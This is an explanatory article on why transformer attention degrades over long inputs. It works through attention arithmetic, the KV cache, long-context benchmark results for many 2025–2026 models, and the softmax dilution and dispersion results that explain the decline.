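# Why transformer attention degrades over long contexts, and whether added memories help

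## How attention reads a long text

Language models can now accept inputs the length of several books, but many use a long input less reliably than a short one, a decline popularly called context rot. A language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most large ones use the transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, lets the network draw on any earlier part of a text while it processes a later part. Researchers have traced context rot to several mechanisms, and some have proposed adding separate memories to reduce it. Both the explanations and the proposed remedies depend on how attention works.

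Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The model then turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or roughly 400 tokens per page.

### One attention head, worked through

Attention happens in units called heads. For each token, a head computes three vectors by multiplying the token's vector by each of three matrices learned in training. The query represents the information to look for in the rest of the text. The head compares the key with other tokens' queries, and the value is the content it passes on when they match.

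Take the token at position t, with query qₜ. The head compares this query with the key kᵢ of every token from the start of the text up to and including position t, and turns the comparisons into a weighted sum of the values vᵢ:

score: sᵢ = qₜ · kᵢ / √d

share: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ))

output: oₜ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

The dot in the first line is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It is large when the query and key point in similar directions. d is the number of entries in each vector. The middle line is the softmax function, which converts any list of scores into positive fractions that sum to one. Below, "attention score" means the match before the softmax, and "attention share" means the fraction after it. Many papers call these the "logit" and the "attention weight".

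Suppose a text begins "Anna sold her" and the model is processing "her". Let d be 4, so √d is 2, and let each value have two numbers. The figures are invented.

| Token | Dot product with the query of "her" | Score | Exponential of score | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| sold | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 4) |
| her | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

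The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the shares. The output is 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 4) + 0.245 × (2, 2), or about (3.15, 0.85), which is close to the value of "Anna" but still a blend. An exponential is never zero, so even "sold", which matched worst, contributes 9 percent, and any further token would add to the sum. The shares depend only on the differences between scores. A token that scores 1 higher than another gets a share about 2.7 times as large, and one that scores 2 higher gets a share about 7.4 times as large.

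Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where small changes to the model barely alter the output, which stalls training.

### Heads, layers, mask and position

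Blending vectors loses detail, which the 2017 paper described as "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions". To counter this, the original model ran eight heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices and working with vectors of length 64. One head might link a pronoun to a name while another links a verb to its object. A layer joins the heads' outputs, adds the result to the incoming vector, and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network that treats each token separately. The model stacked six such layers in each half of the network. Later layers can use what earlier layers have added to the vectors, so once one layer has mixed "Anna" into "her", the next can get Anna's name from the token "her".

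The original transformer had one half that read the source sentence and another that wrote the translation. Most language models keep only the writing half, which applies a causal mask. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so its share is exactly zero. A token's vectors therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it. When a question follows a long document, the document's keys and values cannot reflect the question. The mask also creates a bottleneck at the end of the text. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) points out that the prediction of the next token usually depends only on the last token's final vector, so whatever the model uses from the whole text has to reach that vector.

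The formula for a head does not include word order. Swapping two earlier tokens, along with their keys and values, leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so a head at a later token would produce the same output for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The causal mask supplies some information about order, since each token attends to a different stretch of text, but most designs also include a position encoding, which represents where tokens are or how far apart they are. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector. Later models more often use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

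### The KV cache and the context window

Because of the mask, later tokens can't change an earlier token's keys and values, so a model can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. The cache is a short-term memory that the system discards when the job is done. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the feed-forward networks, which hold knowledge from training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

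The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model with L layers and H key-value heads per layer stores L × H key-value pairs for every token (*KV²*, 2026). For example, a model with 60 layers and 8 such heads per layer would store 480 pairs per token, or 96 million for a text of 500 pages. For each token it writes, the model reads all the pairs stored for each standard attention layer. The load is heaviest for agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results. Wong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TesseraKV* that an agent on software-repair tasks reads more than 200 tokens of context over a session for every token it generates, compared with 2.3 in ordinary chat. They also found that the median context grew a hundredfold from the first turn of such a session to the last.

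The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in, including its own reply. Windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to millions, according to Wong and colleagues. A window of one million tokens, or about 2,500 pages, is typical for late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a model the company released on September 1, lists a window of that size and replies of up to 128,000 tokens. The size of the window doesn't measure how well the model uses the text that fits in it.

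### Why distance was not expected to matter

A contract might name the tenant, Ruth Okafor, on page 1 and from then on say only "the tenant". If a clause on page 300 obliges the tenant to repair the roof, a model asked who must pay has to combine two passages about 120,000 tokens apart. This is a long-range dependency, which *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) defines as a case where tokens very far apart must be processed together to produce the correct output.

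Recurrent networks, which dominated language modelling before the transformer, handled such cases poorly. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a state, a fixed-length vector that it recomputes from the previous state and each new token. For the name on page 1 to influence page 300, it has to survive about 120,000 rewrites of that state. Learning to preserve it is even harder, because training works backwards from an error to whatever contributed to it, and in a recurrent network the correction passes through every intermediate step. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) expresses this correction as a product with one factor per step. If every factor stays below some number smaller than one, the product shrinks exponentially with distance. At 0.99 per step, about 0.00004 of the signal is left after 1,000 steps. Because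 of this vanishing gradient problem, a network may never learn that the two passages are connected.

Later recurrent designs, above all the long short-term memory network (LSTM), eased the problem without removing it. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) cut, shuffled or replaced parts of the text preceding a trained LSTM language model's predictions to see which changes hurt them. Text more than about 200 tokens back made almost no difference. Beyond 50 tokens, the model still responded to which words had occurred but no longer to their order, so it retained something like the topic. Changing the size of the network did not extend the range. A cache that recorded earlier words and let the model copy them did help with distant words. This hinted that the LSTM had trouble carrying information forward and that direct access to earlier words might fix it.

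Attention compares the query on page 300 directly with the key from page 1 in a single operation, so nothing in between can overwrite the key. Vaswani and colleagues gave this direct access as one of three arguments for the design, along with the amount of computation and parallel processing. They compared the longest path a signal must travel between any two positions in a text of n tokens. This path grows in proportion to n in a recurrent layer but stays constant in an attention layer. They argued that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn.

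The argument is narrower than its later reputation tends to suggest, because it concerned learning and considered sentences for translation, which usually have fewer tokens than the 512 numbers in a token's vector. For very long texts, "Attention Is All You Need" suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood of r tokens, which lengthens the path to about n/r steps. Many current models partly do something similar. Wong and colleagues describe recent long-context designs as mostly local layers, which cover a sliding window of nearby text or use a form of recurrence, with a few global attention layers among them. Through local layers alone, with a sliding window of 4,000 tokens, information from page 1 would need at least 30 steps to reach page 300. Only the global layers in these models can carry it there in one step.

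### A short path and a weak signal

Performance can fall even where the path is one step long. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, warns that "as token count grows, accuracy and recall degrade". Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that models with windows of 128,000 tokens make effective use of far less. They attribute the gap to limited training at positions far into the text, position encodings that lose their ability to distinguish distant positions, and crowding in the softmax.

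A wrong answer is harder to explain in a transformer than in a recurrent network, whose state may have lost the name by page 300. A transformer with a complete KV cache still holds the name's keys and values unchanged, so a wrong answer means that the model failed to retrieve or use them.

Path length is the number of steps between two tokens and doesn't measure how much information passes along them. If the last token gives "Okafor" an attention share of 0.001, the name is one step away, but only a thousandth of its value vector enters the blend. Barbero and colleagues generalized this by deriving an upper limit on how strongly the last token's final vector can respond to a change in an earlier token. The limit adds up all routes from the earlier token through the layers, with each route weighted by the product of the attention shares along it and an allowance for the vector that each layer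 passes on unchanged. The derivation treats attention shares as independent of the input, although they actually depend on it, so the result describes how signals can weaken but does not predict when a given model will fail.

Their experiments show a failure at very short range. They gave Gemini 1.5, a 2024 Google model, a row of ones ending in a single zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, a tiny part of its window, the model began to answer "one". It found a zero at the start of the row much more easily, and a hint to check carefully helped a lot. Google has replaced that model several times since, but the example distinguishes the distance to an item from the amount of other material around it, which the term "long context" tends to merge.

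Networks of more than one design can reach more text than they use. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022), which describes a hybrid of attention and recurrence, calls the span a network can reach "theoretical" because the network may not learn to use that much context. But it also reports some accurate predictions that depended on text more than 60,000 tokens back.

### What can decline

"Performance" covers at least three abilities, and a model can lose one while keeping another. The simplest is finding an item when asked for it, such as the tenant's name on page 1. In principle, this requires only one good match between a query and a key.

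Reasoning with several passages is harder than finding one. Suppose the contract sets the rent on page 3, raises it on page 120 and grants a temporary reduction on page 250. To work out what Okafor owes for a particular March, the model has to find all three clauses, put them in order and do the arithmetic. The more clauses a question requires, the more likely the model is to get at least one wrong. If it retrieves any single clause correctly 95 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it retrieves all five clauses in a set correctly only 77 times in 100, before counting any reasoning errors.

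Staying consistent over a long session is also a different problem, because the model writes part of its own input. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that every user message and reply accumulates in the window. A model that agreed in its second reply to give all sums in euros may switch to dollars in its fortieth, even though the instruction is still in the cache and the model could quote it if asked. The forty-first reply then builds on text that includes the mistake.

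## How far performance falls as inputs grow

Researchers first measured context rot by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking a model for it. Greg Kamradt published this needle test in 2023, using Paul Graham's essays as the long text. The tester inserts a sentence about, say, a classmate's best writing advice, asks what the advice was, and repeats the test with longer texts and the sentence in other places. Mai and Attia report in *HELM Long Context*, which introduces a Stanford University leaderboard, that some early long-context models failed. By July 2025 the leading models scored almost perfectly, and Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that many people concluded from this that the problem of handling long contexts was largely solved.

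The needle test is easy because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, and nothing else in the text resembles that sentence. Later tests remove one of these aids or require the model to combine several facts.

### Harder tests and early results

RULER (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing a chain of references, aggregating information and answering questions. Software generates the inputs at any length a tester chooses. In two of the question-answering tasks, it lengthens the input by mixing more passages from the same dataset in with those that contain the answer. In early results, the length most models could use effectively was rarely more than half the length their developers claimed, according to *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026).

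BABILong, by Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), scatters the facts for 20 kinds of reasoning problem through documents of up to 10 million tokens. For example, the model might have to work out where an apple is from one sentence in which Mary picks it up and a distant one in which she goes to the garden. The problems include chaining facts, counting and keeping lists.

NoLiMa, by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), removes the words shared by the question and the passage that answers it. For example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. Scores dropped significantly as inputs grew. However, answering this question requires knowing that Kiasma is in Helsinki, and Chroma found that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's question-passage pairs need outside knowledge of this kind. The test therefore combines the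 difficulty of finding a passage without shared words with that of applying outside knowledge.

MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart. Google researchers introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI later released an open version. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, and several requests are identical, such as "write a poem about tapirs". At the end, the model has to reproduce one of them, for example the second tapir poem, with a given string of random characters in front. According to Mai and Attia, a reply without the string gets zero, and software scores any other reply by its similarity to the correct text. The wrong tapir poem can still earn partial credit, so a score of 74 percent doesn't mean that 74 percent of the replies were right.

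Test inputs have often been shorter than models' context windows. The Stanford leaderboard compared ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens on MRCR and four other tasks, but it capped inputs at about 128,000 words so that every model could take them. Its scores therefore provide little evidence of how well a model uses most of a million-token window.

### Eighteen models in 2025

Chroma, which builds retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in the limits of long inputs, tested 18 models in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and several Qwen3 models. The main experiments kept a question and its evidence fixed and varied the text around them, using eight input lengths and eleven positions for the evidence. Accuracy fell as inputs grew in all of these experiments. However, longer inputs also contain more text that competes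 with the evidence, and this design does not separate that effect from the effect of length itself.

For each of two questions, the researchers wrote eight alternative pieces of evidence and measured how similar in meaning each was to the question. In short inputs, the stronger models answered well even when the similarity was low, so the questions themselves were not too hard. As inputs grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar pairs. The position of the evidence made no notable difference, although other tests have found that models use the middle of a text less well than its ends.

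The next experiment added distractors, sentences that resemble the evidence but do not answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave a professor's advice and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences grew with input length. When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which is harder for a user to notice.

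All 18 models found a stray sentence more easily when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay, although one might expect it to stand out more in the coherent essay. The topic of the surrounding text had a less consistent effect. In Graham's essays, models found evidence on an unrelated topic more easily than evidence on the essays' own topics, but in research papers the difference was minimal. Chroma did not identify a mechanism behind any of these results.

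A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did worse with a full history of about 113,000 tokens than with a version of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. For one question, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the history did not give the dates of two events. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained.

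The simplest task was to copy a series of words exactly. The series repeated one word, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among many instances of "apple", and ran from 25 to 10,000 words. Every model tested on this task copied less accurately as the series grew. Models placed the odd word most reliably when it came early, and they often kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce unrelated characters, and at 5,000 words Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Because the output grows with the input, this experiment can't separate problems with reading from problems with writing.

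### Retrieval scores in 2026

OpenAI's models have since improved greatly on MRCR. The table gives their scores, in percent, on version 2 of the test with eight identical requests. The scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and those for the two later models come from its *GPT-6 Astra*. A dash means the announcement gives no score for that range.

| Model | Date in 2026 | 4,000–8,000 tokens | 128,000–256,000 | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
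|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | by March | 97.3 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 98.1 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | – | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by early September | – | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

In the longest range, the score doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, stayed level with GPT-5.6 Sol, and then rose by more than 20 points with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scores slightly lower in that range than in the one below, but most of the steep decline that GPT-5.4 showed half a year earlier is gone. Differences of a few points mean little, because the scores do not fall smoothly. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 83.1 percent between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens and 87.5 percent in the next range up.

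Comparisons between companies are less certain. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns that MRCR scores from different sources can't be compared directly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and an independent leaderboard run the test with different reasoning settings. OpenAI's April table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.2 percent between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens and at 32.2 percent in the longest range, far behind GPT-5.5.

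The models rank differently on Graphwalks, another test in the same table, which fills the input with a list of links between randomly named nodes. In one variant, the model must find the nodes it can reach from a given node in a set number of steps. At 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.9 on this variant, GPT-5.5 scored 73.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 62.5. At one million tokens, GPT-5.5 fell to 45.4 and GPT-5.4 to 9.4, while Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 4.7, scored 41.2. On a simpler variant, which asks for the nodes that link directly to a given one, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.5 at one million tokens by 72.0 to 58.5. A model that is poor at telling identical requests apart can therefore still be comparatively good at following links.

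Anthropic's models improved on Graphwalks later in the year. The website Agentpedia, citing the company's June system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the multi-step variant at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. As Chroma points out, a longer Graphwalks input contains a larger graph, so part of any decline comes from the extra work. The benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, for the model Anthropic released in November, covers coding, science, computer use and robotics but includes neither MRCR nor Graphwalks.

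### Following changes through a text

The answer to an MRCR question appears word for word in the input, whereas in state tracking a model has to follow a quantity or situation through a series of changes to reach a result the text never states. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) contains six tasks of this kind, with results for 30 models published in October. One is a cup game with 100 tables, each with five cups and three hidden balls. The text lists swaps at randomly chosen tables, and the model has to give the final positions at one table. Only about one swap in a hundred happens at that table, and the model has to find those swaps and apply them in order. In other tasks, the model tracks piles of coins, the buy and sell orders in a market, or the code of a real software project as programmers edit it.

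For comparison, the researchers tested the same models' recall with harder needle tests from RULER and a lookup task from another benchmark. They also ran Graphwalks and a version of MRCR with four identical requests. The table shows how five open models' scores changed between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The last column gives state-tracking scores in standard deviations from the average over all models and lengths.

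| Model | Recall | Graphwalks | MRCR | State tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (instruction-tuned) | 100.0 → 99.1 | 75.1 → 42.7 | 91.1 → 62.8 | 0.31 → −0.46 |
| Kimi Linear (instruction-tuned) | 99.2 → 98.4 | 68.5 → 55.1 | 94.3 → 81.5 | −0.15 → −0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.2 → 93.8 | 78.3 → 78.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.97 → −0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2 → 52.6 | 75.8 → 24.1 | 75.1 → 19.9 | 1.34 → −0.59 |
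| Llama 3.1 70B (instruction-tuned) | 99.9 → 37.8 | 24.2 → 7.5 | 57.2 → 12.0 | 0.51 → −0.45 |

Recall hardly changes for Gemma 4 and Kimi Linear, while every other measure falls. Qwen3.5-35B does as well on Graphwalks at 128,000 tokens as at 8,000, but its state tracking drops from well above average to well below. It scores zero on MRCR even with the shortest inputs, so length can't be the cause; it may have left out the required string. Llama 3.1, from 2024, loses most of its recall as well. Age is not the only factor, because recall in Nemotron 3 30B, from December 2025, falls from 88.8 to 52.0 percent.

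Commercial models track changes better, but their performance also falls as inputs grow. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash all scored about two standard deviations above average at 8,000 tokens. By 128,000 tokens, Sol had fallen to 1.28, Opus to 0.82 and Gemini to 0.52, with the other two in between. At 512,000 tokens, all five still scored close to the maximum on recall, but on the cup, coin and market tasks they often did no better than a naive guess, such as assuming that the piles of coins had not changed.

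These declines reflect more than length, because a longer input in most of the tasks also contains more changes to follow. Even a model that follows each change with 99.9 percent accuracy has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 changes without a mistake. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to use code, although a short program could solve the cup game exactly. They gave reasoning models about 16,000 tokens for thinking, and several open models used them all up writing out one swap after another. Doubling the limit helped little. The results show what models can follow unaided, and an agent with programming tools might do much better.

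The benchmark has six further tasks in which longer inputs should help because they contain more examples to learn from. In one, the model is given a chess player's past games and predicts that player's next move. Some models benefited from the additional examples, but most did not. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 0.68 to 0.93 standard deviations above average on these tasks, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 1.59 to 1.24.

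### Long searches and scattered evidence

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, October 2026) suggests that the structure of a question can matter more than the length of the text. It gave models the reference lists of recent scientific papers and asked whether a chain of citations connected two of the papers. The next step is often unclear, unlike in RULER or BABILong, because a paper may cite several others and most of the paths don't reach the second paper. The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and three Qwen3.5 models.

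Only two of the eight models were tested at different input lengths, with unrelated text or separate citation networks as padding. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71 percent at 200,000 tokens, 64 percent at 500,000 and 60 percent at 922,000. Neither change is statistically significant. With at most 100 questions per length, Gemini's 11-point drop could easily be due to chance, but the experiment is also too small to rule out a real decline of that size.

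Longer chains had a clearer effect. With inputs held at 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 83 to 87 percent of questions correctly when the path ran through up to 16 papers and 59 percent when it ran through 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75 percent at 8 papers to 54 percent at 32. Luna and the three Qwen models never gave the right number when asked how many papers a given paper was connected to. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 79 percent of these counts right in networks of 100 papers and 25 percent in networks of 250.

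Tran and Saparov also found signs that the weaker models stop searching early. On multiple-choice questions, Luna scored 68 percent and Qwen3.5-35B 72 percent. The researchers then added the option that none of the listed papers was connected, which was always wrong. The two models' scores fell to 14 and 15 percent, mostly because they chose the new option, and they wrote about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97 percent. Both versions used the same text and required the same search, so the low scores do not show that the two weaker models were unable to follow the longer chains.

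Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B on more ordinary questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They took the 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources and described each by three properties besides length. Evidence scope is the fraction of the document that the model needs. Evidence dispersion is the fraction of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before.

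Suppose a contract of 100,000 tokens has two relevant clauses of 500 tokens each. The scope is 1 percent wherever the clauses appear. The dispersion is 0.1 if 9,900 of the 99,000 irrelevant tokens lie between them, and 0.8 if 79,200 do.

The researchers ranked each source's questions by document length and compared the 25th percentile with the 75th. Scores were 1.66 percentage points lower on average for the longer documents. The same comparison showed drops of 2.14 points for scope, 1.60 for depth and 1.10 for dispersion. Length also mattered more when evidence was scattered, with a drop of 2.01 points at high dispersion and 1.13 at low. The difference between those two drops is statistically significant but under one point (95 percent confidence interval, 0.32 to 1.45), although the paper's abstract says performance on scattered evidence degrades "sharply". It remained unclear whether length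 also matters more for deeper reasoning.

These effects look small beside the declines in state tracking, partly because the comparison leaves out the shortest and longest quarters of each source's documents. They are also associations, because the researchers compared different questions instead of lengthening the text around a fixed question. They suggest testing fixed questions next.

### Why one effective length misleads

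Evaluators sometimes reduce results like these to an effective context length, the longest input at which a model's score stays above some threshold. On MRCR, GPT-5.4 has an effective length of 256,000 tokens if the threshold is 75 percent and 128,000 if it is 85 percent. GPT-5.5 has no clear effective length at the 85 percent threshold, because its score falls below 85 percent between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens and rises above it again in the next range.

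The task matters even more. At the same 85 percent threshold, Gemma 4 31B has an effective length of at least 128,000 tokens on recall. On MRCR with four identical requests, it passes at 8,000 tokens but scores only 73.8 percent at 16,000, and on Graphwalks it misses the threshold even at 8,000. GPT-5.6 Sol performs better, but its results also vary by task. It scores 91.5 percent on MRCR between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but its state-tracking performance drops noticeably between 16,000 and 32,000.

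The decline in state tracking is well documented for the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and many open models. The October studies did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra may still have the same problem despite its near-perfect MRCR scores, since GPT-5.6 Sol and several open models retrieved well even as their state-tracking scores fell as inputs grew.

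## Why each token's share of attention shrinks

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that under the softmax, every token added to a text, even an irrelevant one, lowers the attention shares of all the others. This effect is called dilution, or dispersion in many papers. It does less harm the further the relevant token's score is above the rest.

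Take the contract that names the tenant on page 1. Suppose that when a model processes a question at the end, one head gives the name a score C higher than the other N − 1 tokens, which all score the same. Only differences between scores matter, so the others can count as zero, and each adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum in the softmax:

share of the name = e^C / (e^C + N − 1)

With C = 5, the name gets 148 times as much attention as any other single token, at any context length. Its share of the total still falls toward zero as the number of other tokens grows.

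| Tokens (N) | Share with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for half the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 |

The name receives half of the attention when e^C equals N − 1, which takes a lead of about ln N, the natural logarithm of N. This lead grows slowly, rising by only 2.3 when the text becomes ten times as long. A million tokens still require a lead of about 13.8, twice the lead for a thousand. If query and key entries were independent and random, as the scaling by √d assumes, scores would have a standard deviation of 1, and the name's score would have to be almost fourteen standard deviations above the rest. Only training can produce matches that good, and it has to produce them for names and clauses the model has never seen.

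### The dispersion lemma

A head could escape dilution if its scores kept rising as the text grew. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this can't go on forever. Their lemma assumes that every score lies between two fixed numbers, m and M. A token does best if it scores M while all the others score m. Its exponential is then e^M, and the sum in the softmax is at least N times e^m, so

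share ≤ e^(M − m) / N

The same reasoning with m and M swapped gives a lower limit of e^−(M − m) / N. Both limits are proportional to 1/N, so every share, including the highest, must eventually fall in that proportion.

The lemma depends on scores staying within fixed limits as the text gets longer. Veličković and colleagues show that they do in a network with a finite vocabulary, built from feed-forward and softmax attention layers. The vocabulary gives a finite set of starting vectors. The feed-forward networks are continuous functions, so they map a bounded region to another bounded region. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which can't lie outside the range of the vectors it averages. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits at any length, and so do their dot products, which determine the scores. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova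 and colleagues, 2025) extends the lemma beyond the exponential. Any rule that applies a smooth positive function to each score and divides by the total has the same 1/N decline, unless the function takes the length of the text into account.

To show the effect, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. On 16 items, the network was right 98.6 percent of the time, and the head put nearly all its attention on the correct item. On larger sets, the attention spread out towards equal shares. Accuracy fell to 89.7 percent at 128 items, 53.8 percent at 1,024 and 12.4 percent at 16,384, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing.

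This decline probably has causes other than dilution. When priorities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the highest and second highest is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. With more items, the head therefore had to distinguish closer values as well as outweigh more competitors. It was also trained on at most 16 items, so training did not require it to score the top item further above the rest.

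The lemma's limit contains the exponential of the spread M − m, so how much it restricts a real model depends on the size of that spread. Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two versions of Gemma, an open Google model from 2024, and measured the spread in every head. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller version, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 in the larger, with a maximum of 32.7. If the spreads stayed the same on a text of a million tokens, the lemma would severely restrict a typical head, since a head with a spread of 5.7 could give no token more than 0.0003 of its attention. The heads with the largest spreads are hardly restricted at any length in use today. At a million tokens, a head with a spread of 14.8 could still give one token 0.72 of its attention, and for a spread of 32.7 the limit would not start to matter until the text exceeded 100 trillion tokens.

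### When the competing scores are random

In a real text the other tokens don't all score the same. Some match the query by accident, and a longer text offers more chances for an accidental match that beats the right one. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, model this by drawing the N competing scores independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, while the relevant score never exceeds some fixed value γ. They assume that a model whose attention share on the evidence falls below a threshold can do no better than a base rate, such as guessing. If the threshold is one half, a single competitor that scores above γ is enough to push the evidence below it. The chance of avoiding this is the chance that all N competitors stay below γ:

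P(no competitor above γ) = Φ(γ/σ)^N

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. If γ is four standard deviations, each competing score has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of exceeding it. The chance that all of them stay below γ is 97 percent with 1,000 competing scores and 4 percent with 100,000. To maintain accuracy as N grows, the relevant score has to rise with the highest competing score, which grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N).

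The evidence for this model is limited. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences, added up the attention each sentence received in every head of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, and took the logarithm of each total. For Llama, the highest standardized value among the competing sentences averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96, close to the √(2 ln N) predictions of 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04. Gemma's averages were about as close at 20 and 100 sentences but not at 50, where the average was 4.18.

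The match is weaker than it looks, because √(2 ln N) overestimates the expected maximum when N is small. The highest of 20, 50 or 100 independent standard normal scores averages 1.87, 2.25 or 2.51 respectively, so both models produced more extreme values than the theory assumes. Statistical tests also rejected a normal distribution for Gemma's scores. Gemma still found the code in all 30 trials, so the high competing scores did no visible harm.

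A test on OpenAI's GPT-4o hid a fact and several decoys with the same phrasing among sentences from a novel. The model answered all ten questions correctly with 100 sentences and eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. The theory predicts that accuracy should keep falling beyond 300 sentences, and with ten trials per length the initial drop could be luck. In Gemma, raising the number of neutral sentences to 400 did not reduce accuracy. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that N should count only the items that can score close to the evidence, which may be a small part of a long text.

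### Ranking first and holding half the attention

Tokens that score lower than the evidence still dilute its share of attention, because their exponentials add up. A token therefore needs a higher score to hold half of the attention than to rank first. If the scores of N competing tokens are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their exponentials average e^0.5, or about 1.65, and sum to about 1.65 N. The evidence needs a score of about ln N + 0.5 to match that sum, but only about √(2 ln N) to rank first.

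| Competing tokens | Score needed to rank first | Score needed for half the attention | Share of a token that just ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 0.0001 |

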